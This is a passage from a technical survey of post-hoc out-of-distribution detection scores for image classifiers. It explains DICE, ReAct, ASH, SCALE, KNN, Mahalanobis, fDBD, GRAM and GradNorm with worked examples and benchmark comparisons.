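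On CLIP, LogitGap improves on MSP because it leaves out the low logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues instead attribute its advantage to the softmax, which discards information about the size of the logits. But when they included nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 logits, LogitGap's FPR95 was 79.65%, 75.90% and 81.04% on the three sets in the third row of the table, almost identical to the softmax score's 79.67%, 75.85% and 80.98%. The high-temperature limit predicts this match, provided the softmax acts on CLIP's raw similarities. These lie between −1 and 1, so all the gaps are small and a temperature of 1 already counts as high. With about 200 logits, LogitGap's FPR95 fell to 76.81%, 72.45% and 76.38%.

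LogitGap's false positive rate is also provably no higher than that of the softmax score once the temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$. For CLIP, temperatures this high are well within the range where the full mean gap and the softmax score rank inputs almost identically, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a real gain.

Leaving out the low logits doesn't explain every result, though. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested a model that matches audio with text on ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds. Restricting the softmax score to the same top logits as LogitGap raised its FPR95 from 26.4% to 27.9%, while LogitGap reached 17.5% and energy 42.1%. Which logits to include besides the largest may also depend on the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) selects them separately for each network and combines them with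 the largest logit, which lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with MaxLogit.

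## Removing noisy weights before scoring: DICE

ODIN, MaxLogit and energy use the logits as the network computes them. DICE, short for Directed Sparsification, recomputes the logits without most of the last layer's weights and then applies the energy score. Sun and Li (2021) designed it to remove a kind of noise that unfamiliar images add to the logits.

### Where a logit comes from

Unit $i$ of the penultimate layer has activation $z_i$ and adds $W_{ki}z_i$ to the logit of class $k$. Sun and Li call this product the unit's contribution.

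Sun and Li plotted how much each unit contributed to the "airplane" logit of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. For airplane photographs, only some units contributed noticeably. OOD images such as SVHN house numbers also activated many other units, by amounts that varied widely between images. The logit sums all these contributions, so an OOD image can get a high airplane logit without activating the units that airplanes usually activate.

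### The algorithm

DICE needs a set of ID images, usually the training set, and a sparsity $p$, which is the fraction of last-layer weights to drop.

1. Run the ID images through the network and compute the mean activation $\bar z_i$ of each unit.
2. Multiply each weight by the mean activation of its unit, which gives the average contribution $V_{ki} = W_{ki}\,\bar z_i$.
3. Rank all the entries of $V$ together and keep the largest, a fraction $1-p$ of the total. Set $M_{ki}$ to 1 for these entries and to 0 for the rest.
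4. For a new image, compute the logits from the remaining weights:
$$f_k^{\text{DICE}} = \sum_i M_{ki} W_{ki} z_i + b_k$$
5. Compute the energy score from these logits, with $T=1$.

With $p=0$, this is the ordinary energy score. Step 1 averages over ID images of every class, so the "airplane" row of $V$ doesn't come from airplane images alone. Because step 3 ranks the whole matrix at once, some classes can keep more weights than others. For ImageNet, ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048,000 weights, and $p=0.7$ keeps 614,400 of them.

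DICE masks individual weights, so a unit can lose its weight for "airplane" and still contribute to the "dog" logit. Masking the unit's activation would remove it from every logit. The original last layer still predicts the class, so accuracy on the known classes doesn't change. Building the mask takes one pass over the ID images. Each new image then needs one forward pass and a second multiplication by the last layer, using the masked weights.

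Other logit scores can use the same mask, but it seems to help them less. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the mask lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 48.73% to 43.67%, while DICE with the energy score reached about 21%.

### One class with four units

Take a single class whose logit depends on four units, and leave out the constant.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
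| Mean ID activation | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average contribution | 6 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With $p=0.5$, DICE keeps the weights of units 1 and 2 and sets those of the other two to zero. The table compares an average ID input with two OOD inputs.

| Input | Activations | Full logit | DICE logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ID input | 3, 2, 0.2, 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| OOD, unit 4 very active | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
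| OOD, unit 3 very active | 0.5, 0.5, 3, 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The ID logit stays at 8 because the two dropped contributions were small and happened to cancel. Both OOD logits are now 1.5, which was already their average. The higher one was 3.5 below the ID logit and is now 6.5 below it. The lower one has risen, which does no harm here because it is still far below any sensible threshold.

### DICE's original results

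Sun and Li chose $p$ using images of pure Gaussian noise as stand-ins for OOD data, and arrived at $p = 0.9$ for the CIFAR networks and $p = 0.7$ for ImageNet. The table shows FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | MSP | ODIN | Energy | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 48.73 / 92.46 | 24.57 / 93.71 | 26.55 / 94.57 | 20.83 / 95.24 |
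| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 80.13 / 74.36 | 58.14 / 84.49 | 68.45 / 81.19 | 49.72 / 87.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66.95 / 81.99 | 56.48 / 85.41 | 58.41 / 86.17 | 34.75 / 90.77 |

On ImageNet, DICE lowered energy's FPR95 by 18 to 30 points on every OOD set. ReAct, which clips large activations, did slightly better with 31.43%, and combining the two reached 27.25%. Results on CIFAR were less consistent. On Places365, DICE was about 9 points worse than energy for the CIFAR-10 network and no better for the CIFAR-100 network. On SVHN, it cut the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 from 87.46% to 54.65%. The OOD sets were mostly scenes, textures, plants and house numbers, so these averages are weak evidence of how DICE performs on near-OOD images.

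### Which weights cause the trouble

Sun and Li also varied the sparsity. The last row shows the accuracy the ImageNet network would have if it also used the masked logits to predict the label.

| Sparsity $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, CIFAR-10 | 26.55 | 21.92 | 21.75 | 21.76 | 21.76 | 21.76 | 57.57 |
| FPR95, ImageNet | 58.41 | 40.25 | 34.70 | 34.58 | 34.75 | 40.10 | 75.79 |
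| Accuracy, ImageNet | 75.20 | 73.38 | 73.57 | 73.80 | 73.82 | 73.36 | 63.28 |

Dropping the 10% of weights with the lowest average contributions gives nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about three quarters of it on ImageNet. In both networks the penultimate activations come from ReLU units and can't be negative, so the lowest contributions come from strongly negative weights on units that are often active. These weights have a substantial effect on the output, although Sun and Li sometimes call them "unimportant". The weights with negligible contributions are in the middle of the ranking, and dropping them changes little. On CIFAR-10, raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 changes FPR95 by 0.01 points.

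Sun and Li explain that the units at the bottom of the ranking vary most on OOD images. Negative weights may also lower the scores of some ID images. In the four-unit example, suppose an ID image activates unit 3 unusually strongly, with activations of 3, 2, 4 and 0.4. Its full logit is 4.2, lower than the 4.5 of one OOD input. DICE ignores unit 3 and gives the image a logit of 8. Low-scoring ID images like this one raise FPR95 in particular.

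### Does lower variance explain the gain?

Sun and Li's theoretical argument is about variance. If the contributions to a logit vary independently across OOD images, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ for unit $i$, the variance of the logit is the sum of all the $\sigma_i^2$. Dropping some of the terms lowers it:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_k] - \mathrm{Var}[f_k^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} \sigma_i^2$$

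When contributions are correlated, the difference also includes twice the sum of the covariances of all pairs of units, minus twice the sum for the pairs that DICE keeps. For SVHN images and the CIFAR-10 network, Sun and Li measured 6.8 for the dropped variances plus the covariance term for all pairs, and 2.2 for the term for the kept pairs, so the variance fell by 4.6.

The lemma is correct, but it doesn't use the ranking, so it holds for any set of dropped weights. Sun and Li's comparison on ImageNet shows that the choice of what to drop matters a lot. Every method in the table except the first removes 70% of the weights or units and then computes the energy score.

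| What the method removes | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (energy) | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Weights with the lowest average contribution (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |
| Weights closest to zero | 52.81 | 87.08 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
| Random units | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Units with the smallest weights overall | 90.80 | 49.15 |

Lower variance can't be the whole explanation, because removing random weights also removes terms from every sum but makes detection 18 points worse than leaving the layer unchanged.

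Detection depends on the gap between the mean ID and OOD logits relative to their spread. Keeping a random fraction $q$ of the weights shrinks the gap, on average, to $q$ times its old size. If the contributions are independent, the variance also shrinks to about $q$ times its old size, but the standard deviation shrinks only to about $\sqrt q$ times. The ratio of gap to spread therefore falls to about $\sqrt q$ times its old value. With $q=0.3$, that factor is 0.55, so the ratio nearly halves even though the variance drops by 70%.

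DICE avoids this loss because the weights it drops contribute little to the gap. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the average top logits of ID and OOD images grew from 6.67 without a mask to between 7.28 and 8.04 at sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9, while the spread shrank.

Removing the weights closest to zero helps by less than 6 points. Sun and Li attribute DICE's much larger gain to removing negative weights, which pruning by closeness to zero keeps if they are far from zero. A test on CIFAR-100 supports this explanation. Keeping only the highest contributions gave an FPR95 of 49.72%, keeping both the highest and the lowest gave 59.93%, and keeping only the lowest gave 99.70%.

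Variance may still matter, because the lemma covers a single logit and the energy score depends mostly on the largest one. Among 1,000 independent, normally distributed logits with the same mean, the largest is on average 3.2 standard deviations above that mean. Noise therefore raises the energy score of an OOD image, and removing noise lowers it. Real logits are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller than in this example.

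### DICE against energy in recent tests

In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) reran both scores on a wider range of networks, choosing the parameters by the original procedures. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC averaged over six far-OOD sets for CIFAR and five for ImageNet.

| Training data | Network | Energy | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 22.54 / 95.42 | 14.51 / 96.74 |
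| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 22.44 / 95.50 | 22.91 / 95.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 60.59 / 83.29 | 44.91 / 87.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 68.77 / 81.14 | 55.02 / 84.22 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 59.14 / 86.99 | 39.66 / 89.84 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 53.00 / 87.50 | 42.14 / 88.44 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 61.56 / 86.27 | 46.57 / 88.23 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 50.31 / 87.33 | 58.78 / 84.21 |
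| ImageNet | Swin-B | 78.48 / 62.45 | 88.95 / 35.27 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 80.50 / 75.60 | 97.91 / 44.54 |

With ResNet-50, FPR95 on the four OOD sets that Sun and Li used averages 57.7% for energy and 35.9% for DICE, close to the original figures. On the fifth set, OpenImage-O, which contains more varied photographs, DICE lowers FPR95 by only 10 points, and AUROC falls from 87.08% to 85.67%.

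DICE also helps on the other two older ImageNet networks, by 11 points on DenseNet-121 and 15 on MobileNet-V2. It hurts performance on the newer Swin-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with many features borrowed from transformers. On Swin-B, its AUROC is 35%, which is worse than guessing.

Near-OOD results are weaker even for ResNet-50. Hassan and colleagues found that DICE lowered FPR95 from 87.33% to 84.37% across SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O (a set of images selected because they fool classifiers), and left AUROC essentially unchanged. On NINCO alone, FPR95 improved by 3.5 points but AUROC worsened by 2 points.

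*RankOOD* (2025) reports even worse results for DICE. On CIFAR-10, DICE's AUROC was 78.34%, against 87.58% for energy. Energy also led by smaller margins on CIFAR-100 (80.91% against 79.38%) and TinyImageNet (82.50% against 81.78%). The paper's MSP figures for the two CIFAR datasets equal Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD averages, so these are presumably near-OOD results too.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report an even harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's own validation set for mislabelled images and found 655 that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. With ResNet-50, energy and DICE both accept nearly 90% of these images as ID, and DICE has the lower AUROC (66.0% against 71.5%). On the seven other networks, all newer designs, DICE's FPR95 is 15 to 24 points higher than energy's.

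On ImageNet, DICE ranges from about 20 points better than energy, for far-OOD images and a standard ResNet-50, to worse by a similar amount. The original results are therefore a poor guide to how the two scores compare on any other combination of network and OOD images.

### What DICE assumes about the network

DICE relies on familiar and unfamiliar images activating different units. If an unknown object activates the same units as a known class, the mask keeps the weights that turn this activity into a high logit. This probably explains much of DICE's weakness on near-OOD images.

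DICE also treats an activation of zero as the absence of a feature, since dropping a weight has the same effect on that logit as setting the unit to zero. This makes sense after a ReLU, where an inactive unit outputs zero, but less sense when activations can be negative. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for cats and −3 for dogs, and the two are equally common. Its mean activation is 0, so its average contribution to every logit is 0 and DICE will probably drop its weights, although the unit separates the two classes perfectly.

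The position of zero on a unit's activation scale can affect which units DICE keeps, even if the logits stay the same. In the four-unit example, if we add 20 to every activation of unit 4 and subtract 10 from the constant of the class, every full logit is unchanged, because the weight of unit 4 is 0.5. But unit 4's average contribution is now 10.2, so DICE keeps units 1 and 4 and drops unit 2. The average ID input then gets a logit of 6.2, and the OOD input with a very active unit 4 gets 4. The gap is 2.2, compared with 3.5 for the full logits, so DICE makes detection harder here.

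This may be part of the reason for the failures on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, whose penultimate activations can be negative. Hassan and colleagues blame two features of newer networks, layer normalisation (which rescales each image's activations separately) and smooth alternatives to ReLU such as GELU and SiLU. Their own experiments suggest that the activation function is not the sole cause, because DICE still beat energy on ResNet-18 networks trained with SiLU, GELU and Tanh. On CIFAR-100 with SiLU, FPR95 fell from 71.07% with energy to 55.41% with DICE. Layer normalisation can't explain the failure on EfficientNet-B0, which uses batch normalisation, as ResNet-50 does. The cause remains unclear, so on a newer architecture it is safer to compare DICE with plain energy before relying on it.

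### Why every network needs its own mask

The mask depends on the last-layer weights and the mean activations, and both change with training. The order of the units is also arbitrary, since shuffling them together with their weights gives the same classifier. Unit 17 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, even with the same architecture and data. A mask from one network would drop nearly random weights in the other, and dropping random weights raised FPR95 to 76.28% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning keeps the order of the units but can still change which contributions are largest. A comparison of training methods, such as the one by Krumpl and colleagues across 56 recipes, needs a new mask for each trained network.

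In pytorch-ood, a public Python library, the DICE code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.dice*) builds the mask from features and weights that the user supplies, and raises an error if the user tries to score images before the mask is built. It can't check whether the sparsity is sensible, and libraries define that parameter differently. Sun and Li's $p$ is the fraction of weights to drop, between 0 and 1. In pytorch-ood it is a percentile between 0 and 100, and the documentation of another library, detectors, describes it as the percentage of nodes to keep.

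A mix-up is easy to miss because the detector still produces plausible scores. The example in pytorch-ood's *CIFAR 100* sets $p$ to 0.65 and reports an FPR95 of 46.17% for DICE and 46.70% for energy. On the library's scale, that setting drops 0.65% of the weights instead of 65%, so the two scores had to be almost the same.

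## Other scores: clipped activations, distances and feature statistics

DICE changes the last layer's weights and leaves the penultimate activations unchanged. ReAct, ASH and SCALE instead edit each image's activations, pass them through the original weights and usually apply the energy score to the new logits. KNN, Mahalanobis distance, fDBD, GRAM and GradNorm replace the energy score with distances between activations, statistics from several layers, or gradients.

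### ReAct: clipping large activations

ReAct, short for Rectified Activations, puts an upper limit $c$ on every penultimate activation:

$$\tilde z_i = \min(z_i, c)$$

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) based *ReAct* on the activations they observed in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All the units had similar average activations on ID images, but on OOD images the averages varied much more between units, and some were very high. These high activations can add up to a large logit for an object that wasn't in the training data. Clipping removes them and changes most ID activations very little.

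The usual choice for $c$ is the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data, which was 1.0 for this network. Without clipping, energy's FPR95 was 58.41%. Clipping the top 1% of activations lowered it to 44.57%, and clipping the top 10% lowered it to 31.43%, but clipping the top 35% raised it to 74.62%. Sun and colleagues picked the percentile using images of Gaussian noise instead of real OOD images.

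ReAct also works with logit scores other than energy, but it improves them less. On ImageNet, it lowered FPR95 by 27 points for energy, 12 for ODIN and 9 for MSP.

### ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling

ASH, short for Activation Shaping, comes from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It sets the lowest $p$ percent of an image's activations to zero and then treats the remaining ones in one of three ways:

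- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total equals the total before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r = Q/Q_p$. Here $Q$ is the sum of all the activations before pruning and $Q_p$ is the sum of those that remain.

ASH computes the percentile from each image's own activations, so it needs no training statistics. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best ASH-S setting was $p=90$, which keeps about 205 of the 2,048 activations.

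SCALE, proposed by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, computes the same $r$ but prunes nothing. It multiplies every activation by $e^r$. If the constants $b_k$ are small enough to ignore, every logit is also multiplied by $e^r$, and the energy score becomes

$$\log\sum_k e^{e^r f_k} \approx e^r f_{\max}$$

because the largest term dominates the sum even more than before. SCALE therefore multiplies the top logit by a number that depends on how evenly the activations are spread. If a few activations make up most of the total, $Q_p$ is close to $Q$ and $r$ is close to 1. If the total is spread over many units, $r$ is larger.

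Xu and colleagues state that SCALE can't change the predicted class. This is guaranteed only if the final layer's biases are equal across classes, because SCALE multiplies the activations but not the biases. However, accuracy on ImageNet was the same with and without SCALE.

### One activation vector under each method

This example uses an invented image with activations 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a class with a weight of 1 for each unit. ReAct clips at 3, and ASH and SCALE use the two largest activations for $Q_p$, so $r = 10/8 = 1.25$ and $e^r = 3.49$. The last column gives the logit of a second image, whose activations of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 have the same total but are more even. For this image, $e^r = 5.29$.

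| Method | New activations of the first image | Its logit | Logit of the more even image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 10 |
| ASH-P | 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 6 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 20.9, 7.0, 0, 0, 0 | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| SCALE | 20.9, 7.0, 3.5, 3.5, 0 | 34.9 | 52.9 |

The two images have equal original logits. ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE all give a higher score to the image with more even activations, which helps if spiky activations are a sign of an OOD image. Pruning alone gives that image a lower score, because it removes more of the image's total activation.

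Xu and colleagues conclude that ASH works because of rescaling and that pruning is harmful. In their tests on ImageNet, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations and rose as they rescaled with a higher $p$, up to $p=85$. But pruning isn't always harmful, since Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning without rescaling (ASH-P) lowered energy's FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.41% to 50.32%.

### When rescaling fails

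Xu and colleagues justify SCALE with a condition on the activations before the final ReLU. If these activations follow a bell curve, and their mean divided by their standard deviation is higher for ID images than for OOD images, then $r$ is higher for ID images over some range of $p$. They found that this holds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the condition fails on three of OpenOOD's four main combinations of network and training data. On CIFAR-10, the largest activations are lower for OOD images than for ID images, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet. SCALE therefore favours OOD images, and its AUROC is 85.18%, against 90.00% for plain energy. However, SCALE beats energy on the other three combinations, and the condition fails on at least two of those, so it doesn't fully explain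 when SCALE works.

Negative activations cause a separate problem, because with them $r$ no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread. After a ReLU, $r$ is always at least 1. Without one, if the activations are 3, 1, −1 and −2 and the top two are kept, the total is 1 and the top two sum to 4, so $r = 1/4$ and the multiplier is 1.28. If the last activation drops to −4, the total is −1 and the multiplier falls to 0.78.

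The ratio can't be the only cause. ASH-P doesn't use it, yet Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 16.89% for ASH-P on ConvNeXt-B, lower than the 26.86% for ASH-S. Pruning raises strongly negative activations to zero, which discards any information they held.

### Distance to the nearest training images

The KNN score measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows:

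1. Run the training images through the network and divide each activation vector by its length, $u = z/\|z\|$. Store the results.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Sort the stored vectors by their distance from the new one.
4. Use the negative of the distance to the $k$-th nearest vector as the score.

The KNN experiments used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. The score depends only on each vector's direction, because every vector is scaled to length 1. Multiplying all of an image's activations by 3 would triple its logits, apart from the bias terms, but leave its KNN score unchanged.

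KNN relies on OOD images lying away from the training images in this space, but the classes can have any shape. Storing a large training set takes a lot of memory, though a sample may be enough. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) cites ImageNet results from Sun and colleagues in which a random 1% of the training images with $k=10$ gave an FPR95 of 54.32%, compared with 53.97% for the whole set with $k=1000$.

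### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean and takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is

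$$S(x) = \max_k \; -(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Suppose two independent directions have variances of 4 and 0.01 within each class. A deviation of 1 in the first direction adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 100. The score can therefore detect a small but unusual change in $z$, even one that the last layer's weights cancel out.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that if the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the form of a softmax. The converse doesn't hold, so training a softmax classifier doesn't guarantee Gaussian activations. Sun and colleagues tested the activations of each class and found that they weren't Gaussian. With thousands of images per class, however, such a test can reject a distribution that is close to Gaussian.

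The full method also shifts the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and adds up scores from several layers using learned weights. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, FPR95 was 45.5% for the basic score, 7.7% with the pixel shift alone, 8.6% with several layers alone, and 3.6% with both. ODIN reached 13.5%. When a paper reports results for "Mahalanobis", the name may refer to any of these versions.

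Later variants change the distance. Relative Mahalanobis compares the distance to a class with the distance to the training data as a whole, so directions shared by all classes matter less. Mahalanobis++ first rescales the activations to a common length. According to Guglielmo and Masana, this lowered average FPR95 from 69.5% to 46.2% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 52.4% to 38.9% for a Swin transformer on ImageNet, but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% for a ResNet-50.

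### Distance to the decision boundaries

fDBD, short for fast Decision Boundary based Detector, measures how far the activations would have to move before the network predicted another class. The boundary between the predicted class $\hat y$ and class $k$ consists of the points where their logits are equal. Its distance from $z$ is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, $\|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|$. Liu and Qin average this distance over the other classes and divide by the distance from $z$ to the mean $\bar z$ of all training activations:

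$$S_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{f_{\hat y}-f_k}{\|w_{\hat y}-w_k\|\,\|z-\bar z\|}$$

If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the average distance is proportional to the mean gap $U_1$, so fDBD amounts to the basic LogitGap score divided by the distance from the training mean. fDBD has nothing to tune and stores only one mean vector. On a CIFAR-10 network it took 0.53 milliseconds per image, the same as MSP, while KNN took 1.95 milliseconds.

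The score divides by the distance from the mean because activations further from the mean tend to be further from the boundaries too, whether or not the image is ID. On its own, that distance is nearly useless on ImageNet, with AUROCs between 42% and 59%, but dividing by it raised AUROC from 86.79% to 92.12% on Textures and from 90.51% to 93.67% on iNaturalist.

Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, argue that this division adds an uninformative term. Their score, ORA, is the largest angle over all classes between $z$ and its projection onto the boundary, as seen from the training mean. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, ORA's FPR95 was 25.04%, against 32.78% for fDBD. But when they averaged the angles instead, FPR95 was 32.76%, almost the same as fDBD's. The improvement therefore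 seems to come from using the furthest boundary, and doesn't support their objection to the division.

### Gram matrices

GRAM looks for unusual combinations of features throughout the network. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. Let $F_l$ be the table of these values at layer $l$, with one row per channel. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gives the Gram matrix of order $p$ as

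$$G_l^p = \big(F_l^p\,(F_l^p)^\top\big)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each entry separately. Each entry of $G_l^p$ shows how strongly two channels are active at the same positions. For channels with values 1, 3 and 1, 2 at two positions, the entry is $1\times1 + 3\times2 = 7$ at order 1. At order 2, it is $\sqrt{1+36} = 6.1$. Higher orders approach the largest single product, which is 6.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, record the lowest and highest value of every Gram matrix entry for each class in the training data. For a new image, they compare each entry with its range for the predicted class. Only entries outside their range add to the deviation, by an amount that grows with their distance from the range. They normalise the deviation for each layer and sum over layers to get the OOD measure, and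 the score is the negative of this sum.

Gram matrices describe texture and style, so GRAM should work best when OOD images differ from the training data in low-level appearance. Sastry and Oore report their strongest results on far-OOD images, which is consistent with this. GRAM could also reject a familiar object because its style is unusual.

### GradNorm

GradNorm uses the size of a gradient as its score. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compare the softmax output with a uniform distribution, compute the gradient of the difference (the KL divergence) with respect to the network's weights, and expect larger gradients for ID images. For the last layer's weights, the gradient has a simple form. Its entry for class $k$ and unit $i$ is $(p_k - 1/K)\,z_i$, so the sum of the absolute values is

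$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \Big(\sum_i |z_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The second factor hardly varies when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, it is 1.998 for a fully confident prediction and still 1.8 for one split evenly among 100 classes. GradNorm therefore depends mostly on the total activation on ImageNet. Computing it doesn't require a backward pass.

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that it is still unclear why OOD images should have smaller gradients. The formula reduces this question to why their total activation should be lower. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), Ding, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two penultimate units and found that the activations of SVHN images clustered near zero. Cross-entropy training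 does not guarantee this for other OOD images.

### The early ImageNet results

In the DICE paper, Sun and Li combined ReAct and DICE by clipping the activations and then multiplying them by the masked weights. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 on the four OOD sets they used, including the scene dataset SUN. The ASH-S row comes from Djurisic and colleagues, the KNN row from Sun, Ming and colleagues, and the fDBD row from Liu and Qin.

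| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| DICE | 25.63 | 35.15 | 46.49 | 31.72 | 34.75 |
| DICE with ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 |
| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 55.80 | 87.43 |
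| KNN | 59.00 | 68.82 | 76.28 | 11.77 | 53.97 |
| fDBD | 40.24 | 60.60 | 66.40 | 37.50 | 51.19 |

Adding DICE to ReAct helped mainly on Textures and made results slightly worse on SUN and Places365. KNN was excellent on Textures but worse than energy on the other three sets. The averages across the four sets would be quite different with fewer texture images.

Editing the activations can also improve scores other than energy. SCALE lowered fDBD's average FPR95 from 51.19% to 20.85%. A scaling factor shared by all images doesn't affect fDBD, but SCALE uses a separate one for each image.

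### Recent comparisons

Guglielmo and Masana reran the activation methods on more networks, with the best parameters they found for each. The table shows AUROC averaged over OpenOOD's near and far sets. RAS, their own method, sorts an image's activations and replaces the largest with the average largest activation on ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, and images differ only in which units have which values.

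| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 84.03 | 76.76 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 87.15 | 84.27 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 82.27 | 79.80 | 83.80 | 43.32 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 89.68 | 56.18 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
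| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.42 | 59.05 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 90.24 | 82.09 | 86.55 | 83.78 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

SCALE and ASH-S are still the strongest on the ResNet-50, but SCALE does worse than plain energy on EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and ASH-S does worse than energy on all three newer networks. ReAct is more dependable, beating energy everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where it is less than a point worse.

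Demirel and colleagues compared distance-based scores with logit scores on nine ImageNet models. The table gives average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets as the early results.

| Model | MSP | Energy | Relative Mahalanobis | KNN | fDBD | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.95 | 58.41 | 83.29 | 53.97 | 51.19 | 43.63 |
| ConvNeXt | 63.54 | 78.70 | 45.79 | 47.40 | 39.03 | 34.92 |
| Swin | 61.99 | 65.78 | 45.25 | 53.79 | 52.34 | 51.56 |
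| DeiT | 57.48 | 70.05 | 52.51 | 71.34 | 55.98 | 54.16 |
| EVA | 43.75 | 43.40 | 27.45 | 34.19 | 36.10 | 33.37 |
| Average of all nine | 54.78 | 62.18 | 49.50 | 52.43 | 43.90 | 38.34 |

Relative Mahalanobis is the worst of these scores on the ResNet-50 and the best on three transformers, Swin, DeiT and EVA. fDBD beats both MSP and energy on every model shown. These results are for far-OOD images. Demirel and colleagues found smaller differences on near-OOD images, with no score that was clearly best.

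On CIFAR-10, KNN and fDBD lead on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Ding and colleagues report AUROCs of 90.64% and 92.96%, respectively, for KNN and 90.61% and 93.19% for fDBD, compared with 88.03% and 90.73% for MSP and 82.62% and 86.46% for SCALE. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, KNN scores 81.57%, below MSP's 83.34%.

### What each score depends on

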